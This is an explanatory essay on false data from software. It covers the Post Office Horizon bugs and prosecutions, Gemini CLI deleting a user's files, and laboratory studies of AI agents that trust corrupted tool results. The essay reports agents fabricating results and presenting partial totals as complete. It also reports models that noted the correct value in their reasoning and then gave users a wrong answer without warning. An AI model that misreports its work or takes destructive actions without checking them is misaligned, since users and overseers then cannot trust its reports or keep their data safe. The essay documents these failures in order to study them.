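Like other accounting systems, Horizon relied on double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as two changes that add up to zero. Selling a book of stamps for £8.40 adds £8.40 to the branch's cash and takes £8.40 from its stock. The zero total is an invariant, so any other total proves that there is a mistake. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, told the court that this check is valuable because counting cash and stock takes time, so businesses do it only occasionally, but anyone can add up the books at a desk. Horizon Online checked that each group of transactions added up to zero before storing it.

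### One transfer recorded four times

In October 2015 the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to transfer £8,000 to an outreach branch, a part-time service in a place such as a village hall. Horizon recorded £32,000. Fraser traces the error to two small programs, or scripts, that ran when a user logged on and when the system logged a user out automatically:

1. The log-out script failed to close the log-on script, which stayed on a list of unfinished processes.
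2. The user logged back in and recorded the transfer of a pouch of cash.
3. The software checked the list, found the leftover script and treated the transfer as unfinished.
4. The delivery screen stayed open with the "enter" key active, and each further press recorded the same transfer again.

Three extra presses added £24,000 to the ledger, though nobody had moved that money. The zero-sum check could not catch the repeats because an exact copy of a balanced transaction also balances. The ledger looked as if someone had entered the delivery four times by mistake. The Post Office's own barrister suggested in court that an outsider could not have told the difference, which Fraser thought helped the sub-postmasters' case.

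Fujitsu later found other cases by checking a different invariant, that each pouch had its own barcode and could arrive only once. A repeated barcode therefore pointed to a false entry. The search found 112 possible cases since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Staff or sub-postmasters had corrected 108 at the time, but neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office recognised a software fault until late 2015. The barcode check was also imperfect. The Post Office attributed two of the remaining four cases, for £25,000 and £2,500, to a batch of barcodes that were not unique.

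Fraser found that no sub-postmaster had ultimately lost money in the known Dalmellington cases, so the bug does not explain the convictions. It does show how Horizon could create a false shortfall.

### A balance from the previous year

Another bug put old data into current accounts. Branches used a suspense account to hold a discrepancy until someone resolved it. In July 2011 Fujitsu changed the way Horizon archived records. At some branches that had reorganised their stock records in late 2010, the change left temporary entries in the table used to produce trading statements. Trading periods had the same numbers each year, so when the same period began in 2011, the software added the old amounts to the new opening balance.

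The fault affected 14 branches. One had a false loss of £9,799.88 and another a false gain of £3,100. The two branches with the largest errors told the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to find the cause. The errors returned a year later. A branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and engineers found the cause within three days.

Anyone who recalculated the balance from the last correct statement and the logged transactions would have got the right figure. But the false amounts had also passed into Credence, a management database that the Post Office considered sufficient for investigating branch accounts. Comparing Horizon's statement with Credence would not have revealed the error, because both contained it. The signallers on the Cambrian line had a similar problem when they checked speed limits on a screen that depended on the failed software.

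### Why managers and courts believed the ledger

A sub-postmaster who counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's record was in effect doing a correspondence test. A mismatch proved that something was wrong, but it did not show whether cash was missing or the record was false. The Post Office generally assumed that the record was right.

Sub-postmasters also lacked information that Fujitsu had. A bug named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk could stop a branch's terminals from copying records to one another, so that a cash transfer appeared twice. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the underlying problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that nobody had told the sub-postmasters about it.

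The Post Office argued that its procedures caught errors whatever their source. It compared its records with those of clients such as banks, and sent a branch a "transaction correction" if it held the branch responsible for a difference. But the experts agreed that mistakes in the clients' data had led to false corrections. The High Court (2019) calculated that the Post Office should not have issued 23 per cent of the Santander corrections that sub-postmasters had disputed. Worden thought the figures showed that the process worked well, while the judge said its accuracy should have been well above 90 per cent.

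Worden also counted sub-postmasters' scrutiny of their own accounts among Horizon's safeguards. The court rejected this because those accounts came from Horizon. Jason Coyne, the sub-postmasters' expert, pointed out that such scrutiny works only if the person checking already suspects a problem and knows which source to trust.

### The 2019 judgment and the public inquiry

The High Court found that both the original Horizon and Horizon Online had contained bugs that could affect branch accounts. The two experts had seen strong evidence that 12 to 29 distinct bugs caused lasting discrepancies. They also agreed that Horizon had become relatively robust by the time of the trial, so the court mainly criticised its earlier years.

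Fujitsu's staff could also add transactions to a branch's accounts in the original system without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied this, then accepted it shortly before the trial, after a former employee described doing it. An unexplained ledger entry therefore did not prove that anyone at the branch had made it.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the effect on sub-postmasters as "disastrous" and makes recommendations on compensation. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences.

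The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. Yet the Post Office maintained that the system was accurate, and because of that decision, the false figures created by software bugs led to demands for money and prosecutions.

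The Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry* gave 2026 as the expected date for the second volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described that date as doubtful. The police are waiting for the final report before recommending any criminal charges.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. They used to require verification before trusting computer records, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 as an example. The law changed more than two decades ago, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a return to the presumption for practical reasons.

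Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* argues that this effectively reversed the burden of proof, because a defendant had to show why the computer's output was unreliable. Mayer Brown notes that the party making that challenge often knows the least about the technology. Before late 2015, for example, a sub-postmaster could not have produced evidence of the Dalmellington bug, because even Fujitsu did not know about it.

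In January 2025 the UK government published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the presumption. Its press release acknowledged that the Horizon convictions had shown the presumption to be flawed. In response, Probable Futures, an academic research project, proposed that software developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable. The presumption was still in force when Mayer Brown described the law in April 2025. In 2026 the government's website still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence, a label it changes once there is an outcome.

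### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line, where users control a computer by typing instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss of files to 21 July 2025 and relies on a report by the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta. He had asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

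WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives the sequence according to Gupta's analysis:

| The agent's action | The state it assumed | The state in Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder | The new folder existed | There was no new folder |
| Ran `move` on the first file, with the new folder as its destination | The file was in the new folder | Windows had given the file the name intended for the folder |
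| Moved the other files to the same destination | All the files were together | Each file had taken the same name and replaced the one before it |
| Tried to move the files back after Gupta could not find them | The files were still in the new folder | Only the last file remained, and the folder had never existed |

If the destination is an existing folder, the `move` command puts the file there, and if nothing has that name, it renames the file. The agent's commands would have been right if the folder had existed. Listing the parent folder's contents after `mkdir`, before moving any files, would have shown that it did not exist. A check after the first `move` would have limited the damage to one renamed file. Once every `move` had run, reading the folder could only reveal that files had been lost.

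The evidence for the missing check is stronger than the evidence for how the files disappeared. In a discussion thread copied on the website frontpage, the agent wrote in its final message that `mkdir` "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful. But the thread also quotes Gupta's warning that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command-line tool worked and had used AI to write the technical analysis.

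Microsoft's documentation gives another reason for caution about Gupta's explanation. In PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, moving several files to a folder that does not exist renames the first one and then produces an error, because a file with that name already exists. The older Windows `move` command normally prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, although Microsoft lists exceptions, such as when a batch script runs it. The explanation therefore holds only if something suppressed the error or the prompt. The agent said that the files had gone to "an unknown location".

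WinBuzzer reports that Gupta filed a bug report with the Gemini CLI project, but mentions no reply from Google. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*, his post on GitHub, which hosts the project, is no longer there. Without an explanation from Google, it is unclear whether `mkdir` returned an error that the model misread or the harness failed to pass one on. Engineers would need to change the model's behaviour in the first case and the harness in the second.

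An agent can misread even a clear error message. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyses 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. In one, the agent tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message saying that `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission for the task, but the message meant only that `sudo` was unavailable.

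Agents also often skip the check that would have helped Gupta. *Soteria* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require several tools. The rules included looking at existing files before writing and reading each file back afterwards. Without enforcement, the agent broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks. In one task, it only ran one query and wrote a file, without looking at the template already in the folder. When software enforced the rules, there were no violations, and writes fell from 281 to 62. The test measured broken rules rather than lost data, and many unchecked writes probably did no harm.

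### Ways of connecting an agent to an old system

The Windows commands were public and well documented, but an old business program may depend on conventions that only long-serving staff know. The connection between the program and the agent determines which of these conventions the agent can see, and it can also introduce faults. Suppose a drinks wholesaler wants an agent to work with a stock and billing program from the 1990s.

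An agent that queries the program's database directly can see the column names but not the uses staff have found for them. If the program has no place for credit warnings, clerks may have typed "STOP" in the fax number field for years. An agent that reads only the credit limit would approve an order that any clerk would refuse. Default values can also mislead the agent. If the program enters a limit of £99,999 whenever nobody has set one, an unassessed customer looks highly trusted.

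With a web interface, the agent requests particular records and the program returns them in a structured form. If the program ignores a filter it doesn't recognise, it will return too many records, as the catalogue described by Dip and colleagues did. The agent can also receive too few. If a customer has 340 unpaid invoices of £50 each and the interface supplies 100 at a time, an agent that reads only the first batch will calculate a debt of £5,000 instead of £17,000.

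Some old programs cannot answer requests during the day and only export a file each night. A customer who pays at 9 a.m. will still appear to owe money that afternoon. If the next export fails and the old file stays in place under the same name, the data will soon be more than a day out of date. Files from other companies can also change without warning. If a supplier starts counting in cases of 12 instead of single bottles, a figure of 40 will mean 480 bottles, and the agent may order stock that the wholesaler does not need.

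Screen reading requires no change to the old program. The agent receives the text or a picture of the screen and types or clicks as a clerk would. It can read only what fits on the display, so a column eight characters wide might show a debt of 12,450.00 as 2,450.00. A clerk who knows the customer might notice the missing digit, but the agent can't tell from the shortened figure alone that it is wrong.

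An adapter is a program that translates between the agent and any of these connections. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for adapters. The adapter supplies a list of tools, with each tool's description and accepted inputs. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the request to the adapter, which converts it into a database query, a web request or a series of keystrokes and returns the result.

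The protocol standardises the form of requests and replies, but it cannot make the old program's data correct. It allows an adapter to mark a result as an error, but the adapter's programmer decides when it does so. If the programmer has the adapter return an empty list whenever the billing program fails to respond, an obvious failure becomes a silent one. An agent that asks for overdue invoices will receive none and may report that every customer has paid.

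Better documentation could explain many of these conventions, but it must stay up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents often followed outdated instructions even when the code contradicted them.

### Evidence from agents in use

Users have already reported losing data because of truncation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects reports of agents damaging files. In one, Gemini CLI had read only parts of some large files and then overwrote the complete versions with those fragments. It made the loss worse by using a command that restores files to an earlier saved state. In another, it overwrote a project's log, losing the log's history, after the harness had compressed the agent's earlier text to save space. In both cases the agent had an incomplete record of the file but wrote as if it were complete. These are users'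 own accounts, without the logs and laboratory tests that support rail investigators' findings.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The total includes damage from any cause, so it doesn't show how often a false reading was responsible. Nobody can convert it into a failure rate without knowing how many agents companies run.

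There is even less evidence about agents connected to old business systems. Most of the research from 2025 and 2026 described here concerns coding agents or benchmark tasks, in which the files and tools are usually modern and the researchers know the right answer. A billing program with reused fields and missing documentation could be harder for an agent, but it might also have experienced staff who notice odd results. No official investigation of an agent on such a system appears to be as detailed as the rail reports or the Horizon judgment. The court could examine Horizon's bugs closely because the litigation brought out Fujitsu's internal fault records. Companies that use agents may keep similar records, but they have little reason to publish them.

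## What AI agents do when a tool returns a false result

The best evidence of how AI agents handle false data comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers give an agent a task, alter what one of its tools returns, and compare the agent's answer with the correct one. This line of work began with *Tools Fail* (Sun and colleagues, 2024). Three experiments published between September and November 2026 examined how often agents accept false results, whether error messages make a difference, and what the agents then tell the user.

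### False results from three kinds of tool

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second AI model that does part of a task and reports back). The researchers changed only the part of each tool's output that affected the answer. For example, they had another model rewrite search results to name a former German chancellor as the current one.

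The researchers measured two rates. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which false content that reached the agent appeared in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If a model can answer 100 questions without the tool but gives the false search result for 56 of them, its override rate is 56 per cent.

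| Tool | Task | False result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A report with one main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 300 arithmetic problems | A number between half and twice the correct size, with the wrong sign in half of the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

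These are averages for four versions of Qwen3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, two sizes of Gemma 4, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two sizes of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B.

Agents can have good reason to adopt a search result, because their own knowledge may be out of date, and adoption was highest for facts that change quickly. The override rate is therefore better evidence than the adoption rate that agents trust their tools too much, especially for facts that never change, where it was still 54 per cent for search. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered results. However, the researchers had rewritten every relevant result, so a single search gave the agents nothing that contradicted the false answer.

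Agents rejected many results that were obviously wrong. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6 per cent. In the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 56 per cent of wrong numbers that had the right sign but only 15 per cent of those with the wrong sign. Most silent faults in business software would be harder to detect than these obvious errors, since a stale balance or a shortened list looks much like a correct one.

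Errors also accumulated when a task needed two tools. Six of the models had to find a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their average accuracy was over 98 per cent with correct results and between 20 and 26 per cent when both tools returned false ones.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan compared silent faults with faults that produce an error message. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a standard version and a reasoning version that works through a problem at length before responding.

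Kraishan introduced at most one fault in each of 1,920 trials, and later tool calls worked normally. The explicit faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The silent fault changed a number by 20 to 60 per cent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Without being told whether there had been a fault, another AI model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

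| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because an agent that often reports problems will sometimes be right by chance. Suppose that agents would have raised a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials whatever the tool returned. The share of silent faults that they really detected is then

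(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 0.44, or 44 per cent.

The same calculation gives 88 per cent for explicit errors. The correction is rough, but it suggests that agents missed more than half of the silent faults.

The silent fault had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3 per cent of the time, and a run with a silent fault matched a fault-free one 60.4 per cent of the time. However, this measure does not count a wrong figure in the agent's report to the user, and in a business someone might act on that report.

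### A wrong total from half the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined agents' final answers in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. Each task had a second way to reach the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers sorted 2,100 faulted runs into three outcomes: correct answers, including those reached through a workaround; fabricated answers, which stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact; and honest failures, in which the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

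In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the missing rows held $16,750, or 34 per cent of the revenue. The agent correctly added up the rows it received but wrongly described them as all the rows. Rechecking the arithmetic would have given the same total, but a separate count of the rows in the source would have shown that some were missing.

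| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
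| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

An honest failure is like a right-side failure on a railway: the work stops and someone has to deal with it. A denied permission usually led to an honest failure. Partial data was the most dangerous fault for every model, and the table probably understates the danger. The researchers set up 324 runs with this fault, but it damaged the data in only 223 of them. Some calls, for example, returned a single row, which could not be shortened. If all the fabricated answers came from the 223 damaged runs, the fabrication rate in those runs was about 56 per cent.

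A task can also look complete when its answer is wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults copied from production incidents. Among the runs in which the researchers could trace the false values, the values spread to later steps in about a fifth, and about two-thirds of that fifth still passed as completed.

### Why agents accept false results

One explanation is that agents rely on error messages. Although Kraishan's three explicit faults required different responses, such as retrying a call or finding another tool, agents noticed each of them in 91 to 92 per cent of trials. The rate for silent faults was more than 30 percentage points lower. Error messages clearly matter, but agents also pay some attention to content, since they accepted numbers with the wrong sign less readily than other false results.

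Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism that they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. To test this, they kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned:

| Tool's reply | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
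| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is strong evidence that misleading content causes false answers, because nothing else differed between the conditions. The researchers also point out that in 91 per cent of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. That is weaker evidence that the agents were careless, because another identical call would have returned the same kind of damaged data.

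Silent ingestion does not describe every case, because some agents noted a problem and passed on the false result anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning text that models produced just before their final answers. They looked only at runs in which the model adopted the false result:

| Model, in arithmetic problems | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning mentioned the correct value | Final answer warned the user |
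|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The OpenAI and Qwen models are not directly comparable, because OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding or formatting. But the Qwen models often wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that adopted false search or arithmetic results contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure was 1.5 per cent.

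Nearly every model also ran more code when the results were false, which suggests that it was responding to something odd. Repeating the calculation could not reveal the error, because the researchers applied the same distortion to every number in the output. An agent could have discovered the distortion by telling the program to print the number 1.

Kaynar and colleagues found evidence against a third possible explanation, that agents retry a failing tool until they run out of steps and then invent a result because they are under pressure to answer. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated 7.0 per cent of their answers, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that retried it once or not at all. The comparison is not entirely fair, because agents mostly retry after a refusal, and partial data does not look like a failure. But among refusals alone, the fabrication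 rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried.

Repeated failure therefore does not seem to cause fabrication, but a general tendency to supply an answer may still contribute. Agents fabricated 16 per cent of answers even when the tool returned a clear message that the data was unavailable. The rate was about 19 percentage points higher when the tool returned misleading data.

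The instructions given to a model may also affect whether it adopts a false result. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false numbers in a user's message instead of through the code tool, adoption fell from 40.2 to 1.8 per cent. However, the prompt had told the models to use the code tool, whereas they were free to work out the answer themselves when the numbers came in a message. The experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of receiving the number from a tool. For search and the sub-agent, where the models could less easily work out the answer, putting the information in a user's message made little difference.

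### Whether telling an agent to check helps

Yang and colleagues tried adding one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table gives the average adoption rate for each.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge and the limits of the task | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with these, seek different evidence | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
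| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false results most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made some models reject correct results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent. The researchers preferred the instruction to seek different evidence, which hardly affected accuracy when the tools were working. Agents still adopted 70 per cent of the false search results.

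Kraishan added a similar line, telling agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. Agents treated silent faults as problems in 60.6 per cent of trials without the line and 59.6 per cent with it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kraishan ran about 96 trials with a silent fault in each condition, so chance alone could move the difference between conditions by roughly 14 points either way. The instruction to seek different evidence reduced adoption by only about 4 to 10 points, and Kraishan's test could easily have missed an effect that small.

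The experiments also used different models. Kraishan tested the line only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, while Yang and colleagues tested six models, none of them Claude. Responses to the same instruction varied widely even among those six. In the arithmetic problems, the instruction to seek different evidence cut adoption from 60.4 to 31.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano but had no effect on Gemma 4 31B. The wording may also matter, because "seek different evidence" specifies an action, unlike "check briefly".

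Kaynar and colleagues tested an instruction telling agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. The overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, with most of the drop in cases where the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned partial data, the rate was 38 per cent without the instruction and 40 per cent with it. An agent that has not noticed that rows are missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

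An agent may also ignore an optional check. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on maths problems in which one tool result could be false. It compared an optional check by a separate reviewer with a compulsory review, in which the harness sent the agent's first answer back with an instruction to check its work.

| Model | No check | Optional reviewer | Compulsory review |
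|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% correct | 79.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% correct | 80.0% | 100% |

Agents called the optional reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials with a false result. They sometimes checked in other ways, and every answer they checked was correct, compared with 35 per cent of those they did not check. This suggests that the main difficulty was getting agents to check. But the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and only one call returned a false result, so an agent could get the right value by repeating the call. Checked answers would probably not all be correct if an old billing program returned the same wrong balance every time.

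Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents data-analysis tasks in which a tool might attach the highest revenue to the wrong store although the underlying table was correct. When only the first result was false, running the task again helped, even without an instruction to verify. Some of the benefit credited to prompts that tell agents to check may therefore come from the second attempt. When the researchers also corrupted later results, some agents checked and still gave the wrong answer.

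A second AI model used as a reviewer has the same weakness if both models read the same false report. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The system's tools worked correctly, but their printed output left out details such as limits on the search. In one test, the reviewing models accepted incorrect answers 90 times out of 90, then rejected them all 90 times when Jeffries restored the missing details.

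### Whether stronger models avoid the problem

Stronger models usually accept fewer false results, but none of the models in these experiments was reliable with every tool. Kaynar and colleagues found the following differences across all their faults:

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
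| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to how it fails. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 27.2 per cent of its answers when it received partial data.

Yang and colleagues ran a smaller search test on four more capable models, using 90 questions:

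| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the original 14 models, but the comparison is rough because the four newer models were given only a subset of the questions, with one attempt each. The sample is too small to rank the four models. Claude Opus 4.8's override rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 54 per cent.

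How well an agent copes with false results depends on its framework as well as its model. Tao and Yin ran the same numerical tasks in three widely used agent frameworks. When tools returned false results, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 32 to 62 per cent of tasks, depending on the framework, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68 to 85 per cent. Some of this variation may be because agents in some frameworks called the corrupted tools less often.

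The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the thinking versions of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible false results than the standard versions with all three tools. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But in Kraishan's study, reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often than their standard versions, although the reasoning models changed their next action more often and recovered about equally well. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, which may explain part of the gap. A reasoning model could detect a problem in its private reasoning and leave it out of its message, as the Qwen models did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

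Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, argue that stronger models can defer to tools more than weaker ones do. They had small Qwen2.5 models classify research papers with the help of a graph neural network, a program that makes predictions from the links between papers. Agreement with the program rose from 60 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97 per cent at 3 billion and 98 per cent at 7 billion.

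This is weak evidence that capability makes agents too trusting. The tool was an imperfect predictor that nobody had corrupted, and it was more accurate than the models alone, so following it was usually sensible. Mistral and OLMo models of about the same size as the largest Qwen model agreed with it only 53 and 60 per cent of the time, and were less accurate as a result. More worryingly, the largest Qwen model usually accepted the tool's answer after a single call. In 83 per cent of cases, it never requested an available second signal that indicated when the tool was likely to be wrong.

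Models can also rely on their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) analysed more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. In 40 to 60 per cent of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Training a model to rely less on every tool could therefore make this kind of error more common, so the model needs a way to tell which results are wrong.

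*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool approved something spatially impossible. None of the eleven models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, challenged the result. One case is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that asking a different model for a second opinion may not help when all the models miss the same kind of error.

None of these experiments tested the newest models as agents. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade the answers. Newer models may well do better on tasks where they can work out the right answer themselves. Better reasoning would help less with a customer's balance or a stock count, which an agent can learn only from a record.

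## Checks that block a false result before the agent can use it

Protecting an agent from a false balance or stock count requires further evidence. Software around the model can look for that evidence and decide whether the agent receives the value. Dip and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this approach with their system SilentGuard, comparing the effect of warning agents about a suspect result with that of withholding it. Many companies already run simpler checks on their data, but those are designed for other kinds of fault.

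### Data validation and drift monitoring

Data validation checks each record against a schema, which describes the fields, types and ranges the data should have. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* describes Google's version, which hundreds of product teams use on several petabytes of data a day. A validator can reject text in a price field or a negative age. It would accept the count of 300 from the catalogue that ignored a filter, because 300 is a whole number within the normal range. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), on work at Meta, calls schema validation "necessary but not sufficient", since most machine-learning systems already use some form of it and still suffer from corrupted data.

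Drift monitoring compares a batch of recent values with an earlier batch and raises an alarm if the two are distributed differently. It can reveal a fault that shifts many values at once, such as when a supplier starts counting in cases instead of bottles. It is unlikely to detect one customer's false balance among thousands, because a single value hardly changes the distribution.

Even a large shift does not prove that the data is false. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Average activity falls if people listen less, but it also falls if a program fails to match some users with their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. The monitor registers the same change in both cases, but only the failed matching requires repairs to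 the data feed.

These monitors can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on unchanged data for 30 simulated days. With 50 records a day, a measure popular in credit scoring raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every change Singh introduced. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of such methods, does not treat an alert alone as a remedy. An agent may have used a value long before an engineer reads the alert.

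### Rejecting requests that a service would misread

Some silent faults begin with a request the service cannot interpret, and the harness or the service can stop those before any false result exists. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people when the range was written in the service's format, "51,200". When the range was written "51-200", the search found 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter. Changing the job title from "vp" to "vice_president" returned zero results. Every reply carried the status code for success.

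A program can reject a bad value only if the schema lists the permitted values in a form that software can read. Li and colleagues sent deliberately malformed requests to services from 27 vendors, and left out requests that the services interpreted correctly anyway. All 111 requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. A validator in front of the services, run by a company affiliated with the researchers, raised 110 of the 111 errors. It is designed to reject such requests, so that result is unsurprising. The 44 silent failures are more informative, especially as only 15.2 per cent of 721,320 parameters in public documentation had any machine-readable rule.

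The repair can take very little work. One service's documentation gave a single example of a department name and left out the other 17 or more that it accepted. Agents chose an unrecognised name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the accepted names to the schema, agents made this error in none of 89 attempts. A company that writes its own adapter for an old billing program could do the same if someone still knows which codes the program accepts.

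### The count identity

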